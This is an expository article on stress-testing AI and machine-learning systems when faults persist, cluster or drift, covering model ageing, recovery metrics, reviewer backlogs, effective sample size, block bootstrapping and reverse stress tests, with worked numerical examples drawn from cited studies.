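Even a single fault can have lasting effects if later steps build on it. According to AgentChaos, one early fault lowered the success rate of pipeline systems by up to 84 percentage points. In a pipeline, a truncated plan goes to the coder, and the faulty code then goes to the debugger.

An agent's own mistakes can have the same effect. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 5 percent of steps while its context contains none, and at 30 percent of steps once it contains one. Over 20 steps it makes 2.8 mistakes on average, but 36 percent of runs contain none. If mistakes were independent at the same average rate, only 5 percent of runs would contain none. Mistakes also become more frequent later in the run, although nothing outside the agent changes.

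Direct evidence for this mechanism is limited. Woo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gumaan of very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Keeping a record of a failed call in the context raised the probability of repeating that call from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure, written by the surrounding software, removed 76 percent of this effect. But deleting the failed attempt and retrying from a clean context led to the most repeats, so the record also contains information that the model needs.

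The way the context labels a mistake can also affect whether a model corrects it. In another study that Woo and colleagues cite, researchers kept the wording of a false claim identical but changed its apparent source. On mathematics and logic tasks, models pointed out the error 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it no longer appeared as their own thought. Models may therefore be least likely to correct mistakes presented as their own reasoning.

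Woo and colleagues' results don't show that leaving a failed call in the context harms larger models. Keeping the failed exchange improved results by 2 to 4 points on average compared with removing it. But their note described the failure in both versions, so the comparison doesn't show how models perform when the context contains no trace of it. The models also received advice on what to do next, which may have prevented them from repeating the mistake.

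## Performance loss and recovery after deployment

A deployed model may keep the same parameters for years while the cases it processes change. The usual accuracy test can't measure any resulting loss of accuracy, because it splits the available cases at random and the training and test sets therefore cover the same dates. A time-ordered test instead trains the model on cases up to a certain date and scores it on each later period in turn.

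The gap between the two results may reflect easier or harder cases in the later period as well as the model's age. To separate the two effects, a tester can train a second model on recent data and compare the old and new models on the same period.

### How four standard models aged

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested ridge regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Its 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, delays at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. It excluded datasets with gaps or abrupt changes. Every model predicted well at first, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variance in the outcome.

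In each of 20,000 trials, the researchers chose a random deployment date, trained a model on data from the year before it and tested the model a random number of days later. They divided the mean squared error in this test by the error at the time of training, then plotted the ratio against the model's age.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, although they don't say how much the error must rise to count as degradation. Some models got worse slowly, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. For some, the median error hardly changed but the gap between good and bad results widened. Errors could also rise and fall with the seasons. On the weather data, these swings were larger when a neural network had trained on three months of data instead of a full year.

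On one weather dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year while ridge regression stayed accurate. The researchers conclude that data drift alone cannot explain ageing. The choice of model clearly matters, but a fixed model would not keep getting worse if its data did not change. Even steady growth can make a model less accurate. Tree-based models can't extend a trend beyond the range of their training data, so they can fail to predict a slowly rising share price.

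### Gradual drift with a sudden shock

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) simulates gradual and sudden change together. Each of 15 periods has its own logistic model linking 100 predictors to a yes-or-no outcome. The coefficients in each period are a weighted mix of earlier ones, and each coefficient also has a 20 percent chance of jumping to a random value. At period 8, a shock moves all the coefficients between 0 and 90 percent of the way to new random values. Setting the shock to 0 leaves only the ongoing drift, as a control.

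The researchers compared five methods:

- Target-only trains on the current period alone.
- Pooled trains on all periods up to the current one.
- TransGLM pulls the current model towards similar earlier models.
- Maximin combines the models from each period to do as well as possible in the worst case.
- ADAPT, the researchers' own method, considers mixtures of past and current models and keeps those that still fit held-out current cases. From these it picks the one closest to the current model.

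Models trained before the shock and tested after it did worst, and larger shocks did more harm. ADAPT lost accuracy more slowly than the others. But the simulation suits ADAPT, because both are built on the assumption that future coefficients will largely be mixtures of earlier ones.

The researchers then used health records, which also contain both kinds of change. Hospitals switched to a new system of diagnosis codes around 2015, and the pandemic began in 2020. The data came from 412,943 patients with mental-health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham (MGB) and 235,097 at Duke. The models used a year of diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and laboratory tests to predict whether a patient would attempt suicide in the following year. The researchers trained a separate model for each year from 2010 to 2020, using only MGB data.

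The table gives average AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide above one who did not. Chance is 0.5. The last two columns compare an older model with a new one on the same test year. They show how much of the new model's advantage over chance the older model lost.

| | MGB, same year | MGB, older models on 2020 | Duke, same year | Duke, older models on 2020 | Lost after 2 years, MGB (%) | Lost after 8 years, MGB (%) |
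|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.800 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 | 0.818 | 0.771 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.821 | 0.770 | 6.5 | 18.0 |
| Target-only | 0.763 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.758 | – | over 17 |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 0.749 | 0.730 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

At MGB, every method's older models scored higher on the 2020 cases than its new models averaged in their own years. The 2020 cases were probably easier to rank, and the models did not improve with age. The last two columns correct for this by comparing old and new models on the same year. At Duke, the 2020 scores were lower than the same-year averages.

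Maximin lost the least over eight years, but it started from a lower score. If the losses apply to the average same-year scores, Maximin would fall from 0.730 to about 0.718 and ADAPT from 0.815 to about 0.791. At Duke, Maximin lost only 1.8 percent after eight years, while TransGLM lost 24.8 percent. After two years there, ADAPT had lost 2.6 percent and Target-only 11.5 percent.

The change of diagnosis codes affected ADAPT only slightly. ADAPT's model for 2016 scored 0.869 on MGB's 2020 cases, and its model for 2015 scored 0.863. TransGLM's score fell from 0.850 to 0.833.

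ADAPT's advantage may come partly from using more data. Its published formula returns the current model unchanged whenever that model fits the held-out current cases at least as well as the best mixture of past models. ADAPT therefore uses past models only when the current data are too scarce or noisy to produce an equally good fit alone. Including past models in those cases can improve predictions even without future drift.

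AUC also misses some kinds of drift because it depends only on the order of the predictions. If every patient's risk doubled, the order would stay the same, but each prediction would be half the true risk.

### What an average over time leaves out

Suppose three systems each average 80 percent accuracy over ten months. The first scores 80 percent every month. The second scores 40 percent for two months and 90 percent for the other eight. The third declines steadily from 89 to 71 percent and is the only one still getting worse when the test ends.

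Wibowo and colleagues therefore measure the course of the loss, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

- Immediate loss is the change from the last result before the shift to the first one after it.
- The lowest point is the worst result in the observation window.
- Recovery time runs from the shift until performance reaches a preset target, at or after the lowest point. If performance never reaches the target, the recovery time is the whole window.
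- The final level is the last result in the window.

Their shift adaptation score combines the last three of these with the averages before and after the shift. Write M for the lowest point, T for the recovery time, E for the final level and H for the length of the window. B is the average before the shift and A the average after it:

F = A − (A − B)(1 − A)/(2 − A)

score = √(F × E) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − (E − M))(1 − E)]

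F moves the post-shift average part of the way towards the pre-shift average. The denominator lowers the score for slow recovery, but this penalty shrinks as the final level approaches 1. A system that recovers completely just before the window closes therefore receives no penalty for the delay, although the delay does lower its average.

The researchers applied the score to DQN, A2C and PPO, three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Each agent had to reach a goal on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes, one part of the task changed while the agent kept learning. When the obstacles began to move, DQN scored 0.837, A2C 0.446 and PPO 0.386. When the agent's view shifted by one cell in each direction, the order reversed, and DQN scored 0.530, A2C 0.578 and PPO 0.733. Each score is an average of five runs, which often differed widely.

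Two agents can get almost the same score in very different ways:

| | Success before (%) | Lowest (%) | Final (%) | Recovery time (episodes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, coarser rounding when choosing actions | 81 | 76 | 78 | 60 | 0.736 |
| PPO, shifted view | 73 | 54 | 90 | 87 | 0.733 |

A2C's success rate barely changed, while PPO's fell by about a quarter and then rose well above its original level. If a success rate below 60 percent is dangerous, only A2C is acceptable.

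The choice of data also affects the separate measures. Success here is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one episode can change it by at most 0.02. When the starting position changed, DQN's immediate loss was 0.020, which is small but means that all five runs failed the first episode after the change.

The recovery target was 90 percent success for every agent, but PPO had averaged only 73 percent before the change, so it could regain everything it had lost and still count as unrecovered. PPO was also still learning, so its average success rose from 73 to 81 percent even with coarser rounding, though it stayed below the runs without any change. Comparing only the results before and after the change would have made the rounding look helpful.

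### When reviewers fall behind

Many organisations have people check the cases an AI system is unsure about. If the system gets worse, more cases need checking, and if it stays worse for long, this can create a backlog that remains after the system recovers.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models performance loss and recovery in content moderation. The automated system switches between a normal regime that lasts 20 minutes on average and a degraded regime that averages 5 minutes. At any given risk score, an automated decision has twice the expected error cost in the degraded regime. Ten cases arrive per minute, and five reviewers can each handle 1.2 per minute.

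Under the best policy, the system passes a case to a reviewer if the expected cost of an automated decision exceeds the review fee plus the cost of the extra delay. The review threshold therefore rises as the backlog grows. The threshold falls in the degraded regime if the added risk of errors outweighs the added congestion.

If safety rules require people to see a minimum share of cases, the reviewers can keep up in the long run only if their capacity exceeds the average required workload across both regimes. This average doesn't depend on how long each bad spell lasts, but the backlog does. As a calculated example, suppose reviewers can handle 6 cases a minute and must see 4 a minute in normal periods and 9 in degraded ones. The system is degraded for a fifth of the time, so the average workload is 5. Ignoring random variation in arrivals:

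| | 5-minute bad spells, 20 minutes apart | 50-minute bad spells, 200 minutes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at the end of a spell (cases) | 15 | 150 |
| Time to clear it (minutes) | 7.5 | 75 |
| Longest wait (minutes) | 2.5 | 25 |
| Average backlog (cases) | 3.75 | 37.5 |

When errors come in spells that last ten times as long, the backlog is ten times as large, even though reviewers see the same total number of cases. If the extra cases arrived evenly, there would be no backlog, so a test that scatters errors at random would miss it.

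In Wang and Rachev's simulation, their policy had an average cost of 26.05, compared with 27.00 for a policy that adapted to the backlog but not to the regime and 58.37 for one with a fixed threshold. Responding to the regime lowered the average cost by only 3.5 percent, but it reduced the rate of severe errors from 4.65 to 2.54 percent.

The comparison with a fixed threshold is less informative because that policy left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of only 0.22 cases waiting or under review. If the costs are per minute, the paper's formulas imply that a fixed threshold of about 0.31 would cost roughly 24, less than the supposedly optimal policy.

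### People whose assistant gets worse

Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes. In practice, a reviewer who sees the system's recommendation may follow it and repeat its errors. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a protocol for testing this.

The tester chooses a task people should still be able to do when the AI's advice gets worse, such as making correct diagnoses, and measures how well they do it beforehand. The tester then lowers the quality of the advice by a planned amount and observes enough later decisions to see both the drop in performance and any recovery. The tester also records how people use the advice and how well they do when it is correct, because otherwise an interface that makes people ignore the AI could look successful.

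Liu applied these measures to five published studies with a total of 1,074 participants. In a chess experiment, one group received advice whose quality dropped from 80 to 20 percent after the 20th of 30 trials. The share of good final moves fell from 69.6 percent in the ten trials before the drop to 20.8 percent in the next five, then rose to 32.8 percent in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so their own play had not got worse.

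The group kept an average of 38.5 percent of its earlier performance over the ten trials after the drop. Only 4 of the 48 participants with a high enough starting score regained at least 90 percent of it. Ten trials are too few to tell whether the others would have recovered with more time.

In two other studies, people answered before and after seeing AI advice, which was wrong in 5 of 24 cases. The wrong advice reduced accuracy on those cases from 51 to 34 percent in judgements about art and from 51 to 44 percent in dermatology. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial made people better at judging their own performance, but Liu found no improvement in their answers when the AI was wrong.

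These studies don't show whether a run of bad advice does more harm than the same number of bad recommendations scattered among good ones. Scattered errors might be harder to notice, while a long run might give people time to stop trusting the AI. The chess experiment could test this by adding a group that receives the same advice in shuffled order.

### Counts and exposure

Records from real use often contain only a count of failures. Pan and colleagues point out in their work on reliability engineering that calculating a failure rate also requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven, hours of work or tool calls.

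California's records of self-driving tests list the miles each company drove and its disengagements, in which the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes over. Readers can use these to calculate a disengagement rate. Suppose a company reports 40 disengagements over 200,000 miles in one year and 60 over 600,000 miles in the next. The count rose by half, but the rate fell from 0.20 to 0.10 per 1,000 miles.

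A statistical model can make this adjustment by treating the expected count as miles multiplied by a rate, then estimating how the rate changes with time or software version. Some miles are still harder than others, so if the company moved most of its testing from city streets to motorways, the rate could halve without any improvement in the system. The rate also depends on how readily test drivers take over, so a more cautious driver can make the same system look worse.

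Disengagements can also cluster, for example during one week of fog. As with bursts of tool faults, this makes the estimated rate less certain than it would be if the same number of disengagements had occurred independently.

### When the system changes its own data

Xiong and colleagues tested their models on past records, so the predictions couldn't affect any patient's care. Once a clinic acts on a model's predictions, those actions change the outcomes the clinic later records.

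Suppose a clinic gives extra support to patients whose predicted risk of a suicide attempt is 10 percent, and the support prevents half of the attempts. The records then show a rate of 5 percent, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the clinic retrains the model on these records without accounting for the support, the new model will give such patients lower scores. Some may then lose the support that was protecting them.

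The only change is in which patients receive support. Their response to it is the same, but a monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would register concept drift. Similarly, Wibowo and colleagues don't count it as a shift when a learning agent updates its policy and so collects different data, although a tester who sees only the data could easily mistake it for one.

Replayed data can't reproduce this feedback, because the recorded outcomes depend on the earlier system's decisions. If a bank's old system blocked a payment, the record can't show whether the payment was fraudulent, so a new model that would allow such payments can't be tested on them. The tester needs a simulator in which outcomes respond to the system's decisions, or a live trial that assigns some decisions at random.

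Human review can create the same gap. Wang and Rachev suggest that reviewers' decisions could help retrain the model, so sending more cases to reviewers would speed up its repair. But reviewers see mainly high-risk cases, and their decisions reveal little about errors among cases the system classifies as safe. When a backlog builds up, the system also sends reviewers a smaller share of cases, so the model gets less new information when it may be most useful. Sending a random 2 percent of all cases for review would cover every risk level. In the calculated example, this would take at most 0.2 of the reviewers' capacity of 6 cases a minute.

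## Designing a stress test and estimating its uncertainty

A tester who models persistence, drift or context dependence has more choices to make than one who adds independent noise. The early choices constrain the later ones, so a workable order is:

1. State what the system carries from one step to the next and which failure matters. A single crash, a low average and a slow recovery call for different tests.
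2. Choose the component to perturb.
3. Fit the dependence to a log, or set a range of correlation times around the time the system needs to correct itself.
4. Hold the marginal distribution fixed while the dependence changes, and check this by counting the generated perturbations.
5. Run the system clean, with independent perturbations and with dependent ones, using the same random seeds.
6. Vary severity and correlation time separately.
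7. Report exposure, the average, the worst runs and recovery.

In their work on reliability engineering, Pan and colleagues add that the evidence is out of date once the model, its data or its tools change, so the tester has to repeat the affected parts of the test.

The second step is difficult when the tester wants to reproduce a shift seen in real data. The average income in a lender's records may fall because poorer people are applying, or because a software fault is writing zeros into the field. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that either cause can produce the same shift. The tester reproduces the first by drawing more records of poorer applicants, along with their repayment outcomes, and the second by overwriting incomes while leaving the outcomes unchanged. In experiments with simulated faults, separating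 the two causes generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of the gain from repairing the data.

### Pairing the runs

With shared seeds, each episode has the same starting position, task and random draws in every version of the test, so the tester can compare its clean and perturbed outcomes directly. For example, suppose a system succeeds in 80 percent of 500 clean episodes and 70 percent of 500 perturbed ones. If the two versions use different episodes, the 10-point drop has a standard error of 2.7 points. If they share seeds, and 12 percent of episodes change from success to failure while 2 percent change the other way, the standard error is 1.6 points.

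The disturbance needs its own stream of random numbers, indexed by time step. Otherwise, one extra action by the system shifts every later disturbance. Repeating the clean run shows how much results vary without any perturbation. When Zlotnikov and colleagues did this in their robot-tracking tests, the success rate changed by less than one point.

### Why one correlation time is not enough

The agent that makes ten tool calls, with up to three immediate attempts at each, shows why the sixth step calls for a range. The fault rate is again 10 percent throughout, and only the mean burst length changes:

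| Mean burst length (calls) | 1.1 (independent) | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeed (%) | 99 | 86 | 82 | 85 | 87 | 89 |

Bursts of about four calls do the most harm. They often outlast three attempts and are frequent enough to hit many tasks, while longer bursts hit fewer. A tester who tested only independent faults and very long outages would miss the worst case.

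The average also hides how failures are spread over tasks. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt at every task, it will succeed in all of five attempts on about 59 percent of tasks. If it instead always fails the same tenth of tasks and always passes the rest, that figure is 90 percent. Pan and colleagues include success in all of k attempts among the measures to report. For long runs, the tester can report the average of the worst 5 percent of runs, although with 200 runs this is an average of only ten. The report also includes lowest points and recovery times, as in the measures for deployed systems.

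### How much information a long run contains

Successive results in a dependent test partly repeat one another. The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average. For results whose correlation fades as in an AR(1) process, it is the actual number divided by the variance-inflation factor:

effective sample size = n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between successive results. With ρ = 0.9, the factor is 19, so 10,000 frames contain as much information about the average as 526 independent ones. If the measured accuracy is 90 percent, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 526), or 1.3 points. Treating the frames as independent would give 0.3 points.

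The correction can be small or very large. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) used 61 weather forecasts whose successive errors had a correlation of only 0.08, so they were equivalent to about 52 independent ones. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, give the example of a robot whose position errors have a correlation of 0.99 from one laser scan to the next. Over 1,000 scans, the 95 percent interval for the average is 13 times as wide as the usual calculation gives, and the scans are equivalent to fewer than six independent ones.

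For other patterns of correlation, the factor is 1 + 2(R₁ + R₂ + …), where Rₖ is the correlation between results k steps apart. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) calls this factor the autocorrelation time, so a value of 20 means about 20 samples provide as much information as one independent sample. This factor is roughly twice the correlation time used for AR(1) noise, so confusing the two would make the effective sample size wrong by about a factor of two.

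The calculation uses the correlation between results, which can be much weaker than the correlation between perturbations. The road-sign classifier was right on 95 percent of clean frames and 70 percent of dirty ones, and a tenth of the frames were dirty. Dirt therefore explains only 8 percent of the variance in its results. If dirt has a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring frames and nothing else links the results, 10,000 frames give about the same precision as 4,100 independent ones. In a real video the equivalent number would be lower, because neighbouring frames also show the same sign.

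### Resampling blocks and episodes

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the test results and measuring how much the score varies among them. The ordinary version draws single results, which destroys their order. A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring results together:

1. Cut the record into overlapping stretches of equal length, each longer than the correlation lasts.
2. Draw stretches at random, with replacement, until they add up to the original length.
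3. Compute the score on this new record.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores.

*Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) notes that the method understates the variance of correlated data when each block holds only one result. It also describes the stationary bootstrap, which draws a random length for each block. The tester can choose a block length by increasing it until the error bar stops growing, but if the blocks are very long, too few of them remain. *A Comparison of Methods for Computing Autocorrelation Time* (2010) uses a related method that compares the averages of separate batches. It divides n results into n^(1/3) batches of n^(2/3), or about 22 batches of 464 for 10,000 frames.

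If the test consists of separate episodes, the tester can resample whole episodes instead. This preserves all the dependence within each episode and doesn't require choosing a block length. Zlotnikov and colleagues resampled their paired episodes 5,000 times. Rønning and colleagues calculated their published intervals by resampling whole tracks from one dataset of 12 tracks and another of 55. Both approaches assume that the resampled units are independent, so episodes from the same building or the same foggy morning should be resampled together.

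### Counting regimes instead of frames

A long recording may contain 10,000 foggy frames but only four spells of fog. If accuracy in fog averages 80 percent and varies between spells with a standard deviation of 8 points, four spells give a standard error of 4.0 points. A hundred spells with the same total number of frames would reduce it to 0.9 points. Adding frames to the four spells barely helps, because it only measures the same spells more precisely. The tester also has to estimate the variation between spells, which is impossible with one spell and imprecise with four. With four, this widens the 95 percent interval to about ±13 points.

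Language-model benchmarks have the same difficulty when many problems share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The ordinary 95 percent interval had about the same width in both cases, but it contained the true score 99 percent of the time with 100 templates and only 51 percent of the time with ten.

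Resampling whole templates raised the coverage from 51 to 85 percent. In a set of programming tasks, the interval from a bootstrap over code repositories contained the true score 53 percent of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu therefore estimated the variation between sources from other data, such as the public results of earlier systems, and widened the ordinary interval to include it. This brought coverage to between 93 and 98 percent on the concentrated tests, but coverage fell as low as 76 percent for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. A tester with few spells of fog could likewise estimate the variation between spells from earlier recordings, provided that the new system varies between spells about as much as earlier systems did.

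Grouping also weakens the evidence from a test without failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains that harmful prompts often come in families of paraphrases, and that correlated responses within a family make zero failures more likely at the same failure rate. In a calculated example, a model that fails on 1 percent of prompts has an 8 percent chance of showing no failures in 250 independent prompts. If the prompts instead come in ten families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family, the chance is about 29 percent under the standard beta-binomial model.

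### The smallest change that causes a stated loss

A reverse stress test starts with a chosen loss and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes it, whereas most tests fix the perturbation and measure the loss. Awadid and Robert's *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* describes a simple industrial version, which starts from the largest deviation in a model's behaviour that its users can accept at a stated intensity. If the measured deviation is slightly too large, the tester lowers the intensity until the deviation is acceptable. This shows how much perturbation the model tolerates, although the model has still failed the original requirement.

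Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, search over changes to the whole dataset. A change can move a record's features, as a measurement error would, or give the record more or less weight, as a change in the population would. The weights must still average 1. In words, a model's stability is

the smallest average cost per record, among all changes that raise the weighted average loss to at least r

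and the cost for one record is

θ₁ × new weight × squared change in features + θ₂ × penalty for changing the weight

The tester sets the target loss r and the two penalties, θ₁ and θ₂. An infinite θ₁ allows only reweighting, and an infinite θ₂ allows only changes to features.

Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 records wrong, and the target is an error rate of 20 percent. If the test can only move records, the lowest-penalty change pushes the ten correctly classified records nearest the decision boundary just across it. If each is 0.5 units away and the penalty is the squared distance moved, the average penalty is 0.025 × θ₁. If the test can only reweight records, the lowest-penalty change doubles the weight of the ten errors and reduces every other weight to 8/9. With a penalty of (weight − 1)², the average is about 0.11 × θ₂. Combining the two can give a lower penalty than either alone.

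The ranking of models can depend on how heavily the test penalizes each kind of perturbation. Blanchet and colleagues compared neural networks that predict whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. A network trained on deliberately perturbed records was more stable against changes in features, while one trained to give more weight to high-loss records was more stable against reweighting. Allowing changes to only one feature at a time shows which features a model is sensitive to. The features to which the standard network was most sensitive included an indicator for being American Indian. That network's accuracy was 82 percent overall and 72 percent for the racial group with the lowest accuracy.

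The method can't change a record's label, so it can represent concept drift only by giving more weight to records that already fit the new pattern. It also compares collections of single records, ignoring their order, so it can't distinguish a burst of faults from the same faults scattered through the stream.

Treating each whole sequence as one record only partly solves this. *The fast rate of convergence of the smooth adapted Wasserstein distance* (2025) gives a two-step example. In one process, the first value is 0 and the second is 1 or −1 with equal probability. In the other, the first value is ε or −ε, where ε is tiny, and the second is 1 or −1 with the same sign as the first. The usual Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other, is only ε. But if the values are pushes on a robot that can measure them exactly, the robot can predict and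 cancel the second push only in the second process. The adapted Wasserstein distance, the subject of *Estimating processes in adapted Wasserstein distance* (2020), matches the two processes without using future values. Under this distance, they stay more than 1 apart however small ε becomes.

Later work has not closed this gap. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) starts from a chosen change in a feature's average, such as a higher average age, and finds the nearest dataset that has it. It then tracks the model's predictions rather than its loss, because the altered records have no true labels. When only one average is changed, the nearest dataset is made by adding the same amount to that feature in every record. This preserves the correlations between features but can still produce impossible records.

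For temporal correlation, a tester can answer the reverse question more simply by keeping the marginal distribution fixed and searching for the shortest burst length that causes the stated loss. In the agent example, success falls below 95 percent once the mean burst length exceeds about 1.3 calls. Independent faults already have a mean burst length of 1.1 calls, so the agent tolerates very little burstiness if it retries immediately.

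### Objections to modelling dependence

Extra parameters give the tester more freedom to reach a preferred conclusion. At the same fault rate, the agent above succeeds on 82 to 99 percent of tasks, depending on the burst length. A tester who tries many settings can also find a difference by chance. If two systems are equally good, 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

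The way to keep a tester from picking convenient settings is to fix the parameters, measures and seeds before seeing any results, and to report the whole range of settings instead of one. Publishing the seeds lets others repeat the test, but the tester could still have picked a convenient seed unless the seeds were fixed before the results were seen. Independent noise also involves choices, since the tester picks its size and shape and assumes that the correlation is zero.

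Results also become harder to compare when every laboratory uses its own dependence model. Including the independent version in every test gives laboratories a common reference, and stating correlation times in seconds as well as steps helps when systems run at different speeds. Even a shared scale leaves some ambiguity. Zlotnikov and colleagues applied the same displacements in metres to their three models, but these ranged from 16 to 48 percent of one model's normal step and from 19 to 67 percent of the typical driving steps of the other two. Scaling the displacements to each model's step would be a different test and could rank the models differently.

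Assuming the wrong dependence between faults can mislead a tester more than using plain noise. In the earlier retry calculation, a tester who assumed long bursts when the real faults were independent would expect an agent without retries to complete 86 percent of its tasks, but it would complete only 35 percent. Using plain noise when faults come in bursts can also cause a serious error, because the tester would expect the agent with retries to complete 99 percent of its tasks when bursts of four calls would reduce that to 82 percent.

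A model that fits the data well may still be wrong. Qiu applied the formula for shared sources to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with no recorded sources, by treating each combination of subject and difficulty as a source. The formula predicted that concentrating the test on a few combinations would multiply the standard deviation by 3.14, and the measured figure was 2.87. But the extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels, and holding the mix fixed removed it. Similarly, a run of failures in a log may come from a stretch of hard inputs rather than a lasting fault.

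The best way to check a stress test is to compare its prediction with real performance. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for medical-image classifiers moved to other scanners. For Philips scanners, the standard perturbations consistently underestimated the drop in performance, while synthetic images that imitated the change of scanner gave estimates close to the real drop. When no such comparison is possible, the tester can repeat the analysis with several dependence models and treat a conclusion as firm only if it holds under all the plausible ones.

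### When independent noise is enough

Independent noise is enough to test a fixed model that judges each case separately, if the perturbations are unrelated to the inputs and only average accuracy matters. With the same number of cases, a test with independent noise then measures that average more precisely than one with persistent perturbations.

A test with independent perturbations can be enough even for a system with memory if the real disturbance fades well within one step, because successive perturbations are then almost independent. It is also an easy first screen that can show whether a system fails even without bursts or drift. A pass is less informative for a system that retries, adapts or accumulates errors, which still needs a test with dependent perturbations.
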